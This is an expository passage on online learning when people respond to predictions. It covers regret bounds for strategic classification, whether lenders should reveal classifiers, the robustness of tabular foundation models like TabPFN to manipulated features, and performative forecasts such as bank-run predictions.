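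The method runs a version of Hedge over a list of $n$ classifiers, but approves each applicant unconditionally with probability $\sqrt{\ln n/T}$. With 100 classifiers and 10,000 applicants, it makes about 215 such approvals. Stackelberg regret per round is of order $\sqrt{\ln n/T}$, the same as for Hedge without manipulation. For large $n$, the best earlier rate was about $T^{-1/4}$. Halving the regret takes 16 times as many rounds at that rate, but only 4 times as many with this method. The bound counts every mistake equally, but a lender might find 215 unconditional approvals expensive.

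"Approve everyone" usually isn't on the list of classifiers that the lender is trying to match. Hutton and colleagues prove that a lender who can't go outside the list in this way can't achieve the best rate when the number of classifiers, $n$, is large. In their example, each classifier approves just one profile, and the same unqualified applicant returns every round, able to imitate every approved profile except one. Only the classifier that approves that one profile correctly rejects the applicant. Each wrong choice rules out only one classifier, so with 1,000 classifiers and at least 500 rounds, a lender who has to choose from the list makes at least 250 mistakes on average. Approving everyone for one round would have revealed the applicant's original features, which identify the right classifier.

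An opponent can also make the outside option lead to mistakes. In an extended version of the example, any method makes on the order of $\min(\sqrt T, n)$ mistakes, even though one classifier on the list is perfect. Without manipulation, a learner who follows the majority of the remaining classifiers would make at most nine mistakes with a list of 1,000.

### Should the lender keep the classifier secret?

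A decision maker who revealed each guess in advance would always lose the guessing game. In strategic classification, revealing the classifier can help, because applicants want approval and don't care whether the lender makes mistakes. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result that a lender's regret may never shrink if the lender hides the random draw, but that low regret is possible if the lender reveals it.

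Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who know only the past classifiers, much as college applicants may know earlier years' cutoff scores. The applicants in the study respond to a weighted average of the past classifiers, where each step back in time multiplies the weight by $\gamma$.

Secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma=0.9$. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different profiles that applicants can alter to look the same. One reason is that secrecy gives the lender less information about applicants. An applicant who knows they'll be rejected doesn't change their features, but one who is guessing may change them and get rejected anyway. Then the lender can't tell which of several original profiles the applicant had.

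These results compare worst cases, so they don't show that every lender would do better by publishing its rule. They also assume that the lender doesn't randomise and that some classifier on its list would make no mistakes.

### Tests on pretrained tabular models

*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests how manipulation affects predictors such as TabPFN, a transformer trained on many synthetic tables. TabPFN reads a table of labeled cases, such as past applicants and whether they repaid, and predicts the label of a new case without further training. The synthetic tables don't include people who change their features in response to a classifier.

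SPN, a proposed repair, keeps TabPFN's weights fixed and changes the examples given to the model. It simulates how each past applicant would have altered their features, then gives TabPFN both the original and altered versions with the same label.

A draft of *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* gives results for seven data sets, including credit, income and spam data. In the manipulated tests, 80% of the cases had altered features. These are the average accuracies:

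| Model | No manipulation | 80% manipulated | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 86.4% | 81.2% | 5.2 |
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 81.3% | 3.9 |
| Linear models | 82.6% | 79.5% | 3.1 |
| SPN | 86.0% | 85.8% | 0.1 |

Manipulation eliminated TabPFN's advantage over XGBoost, a decision-tree method that learns from each data set separately. SPN recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, and was only 0.4 points less accurate than TabPFN when nobody manipulated. But XGBoost and the linear models, which had no pretraining, still lost 3 to 4 points, so pretraining on the wrong kind of table explains at most part of TabPFN's drop.

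Lv and colleagues also offer a proof that the bias is unavoidable, but it works only for estimators whose answers always fit the pretraining data. Their Proposition 4.4 implies that if some manipulated data sets differ enough from everything in pretraining, no estimator can become accurate on them, even with unlimited samples. This is false as stated, because anyone can estimate the share of applicants who report a high income by counting them, whatever a model saw in pretraining.

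The repair depends on simulating manipulation well. SPN still beat TabPFN when the simulated manipulation in its examples differed from the kind in the test, but none of the tests used real people's responses. The tests also fix the altered features in advance, so applicants never respond to SPN's own predictions. In the example with classifiers A and B, such a test would have measured a 5% error rate for B, which would rise to 25% once the lender published B.

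### Forecasts that change the event

Some forecasts affect the event they describe, which researchers call *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives two examples: content recommendations can be self-fulfilling, and traffic predictions can be self-negating, because drivers avoid a road where they expect a jam. By contrast, a loan applicant who overstates their income doesn't change whether they would repay.

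Here, more than one forecast can be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a forecast of $p$ makes the actual chance

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right if the newspaper published it. A forecast of 30% would lead to an actual chance of about 25%. If the newspaper kept publishing the latest actual chance, a forecast that started at 30% would drift down to 10%, and one that started at 75% would drift up to 90%. The bank would much prefer a forecast of 10% to one of 90%, but both are equally accurate.

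Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can make a bank run more likely. On the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes a bank run 94.6% likely, for an expected score of 0.054, the best available. A forecaster who maximised accuracy would therefore announce that a bank run is certain, which is both dishonest and harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. They also show that no-regret learning ends up at or near a self-consistent forecast, but low regret doesn't determine which one.

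Economists debated for decades whether accurate forecasts of this kind were possible at all. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they generally weren't, because a public forecast can defeat itself. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that pass a suitable set of calibration tests, however the outcomes depend on the forecasts. As with calibration against an opponent, the forecaster can randomise between neighboring forecasts. If a road jams only when the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, a forecaster who says 49% half the time and 51% otherwise is right on average. (This passes only tests that pool nearby forecasts, since every forecast of 49% is followed by a jam.)

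Calibration can still be a poor goal. Suppose a firm survives if banks lend to it and fails if they don't. Banks lend if the published chance of survival is above 50%, refuse if it is below 50%, and toss a coin at exactly 50%. A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.25 is worse than that of any other forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both score perfectly, and the choice between them decides whether the firm survives. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts can be the least accurate ones available, as the 50% forecast is here.

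When people respond to a decision, better predictions can lead to worse results, even if those people don't affect the inputs or the event. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) consider rangers who predict where elephants are and then plan patrols, while poachers know the true locations and see the plan. Suppose 60 elephants are in the north and 40 in the south, and the rangers divide their patrols in proportion to the forecast. With a 50/50 forecast, the poachers' best target is the north, where 30 elephants are unprotected. A 72/28 forecast is less accurate, but the best target is then the south, where 28.8 are unprotected.

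### Choosing a benchmark

The right benchmark depends on what would have changed if the decision maker had acted differently.

| Setting | What responds | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, or prices that a small trader can't move | Nothing | External regret |
| Zero-sum game | The opponent's next moves | External regret, which still guarantees nearly the value of the game |
| Repeated dealings with one partner | The partner's later moves | Policy regret, if the partner's memory is short |
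| Loan or college applicants | The features each applicant reports | Stackelberg regret |
| Public forecasts of bank runs or traffic | The event itself | The value of the outcomes that each forecast brings about, with calibration as a check on honesty |
| Patrols against informed poachers | The poachers' choice of target | The payoff after they respond, rather than forecast accuracy |

Mohri and colleagues' standard is therefore enough for an inventory planner whose customers ignore the forecasts, but not for a lender choosing between classifiers A and B.
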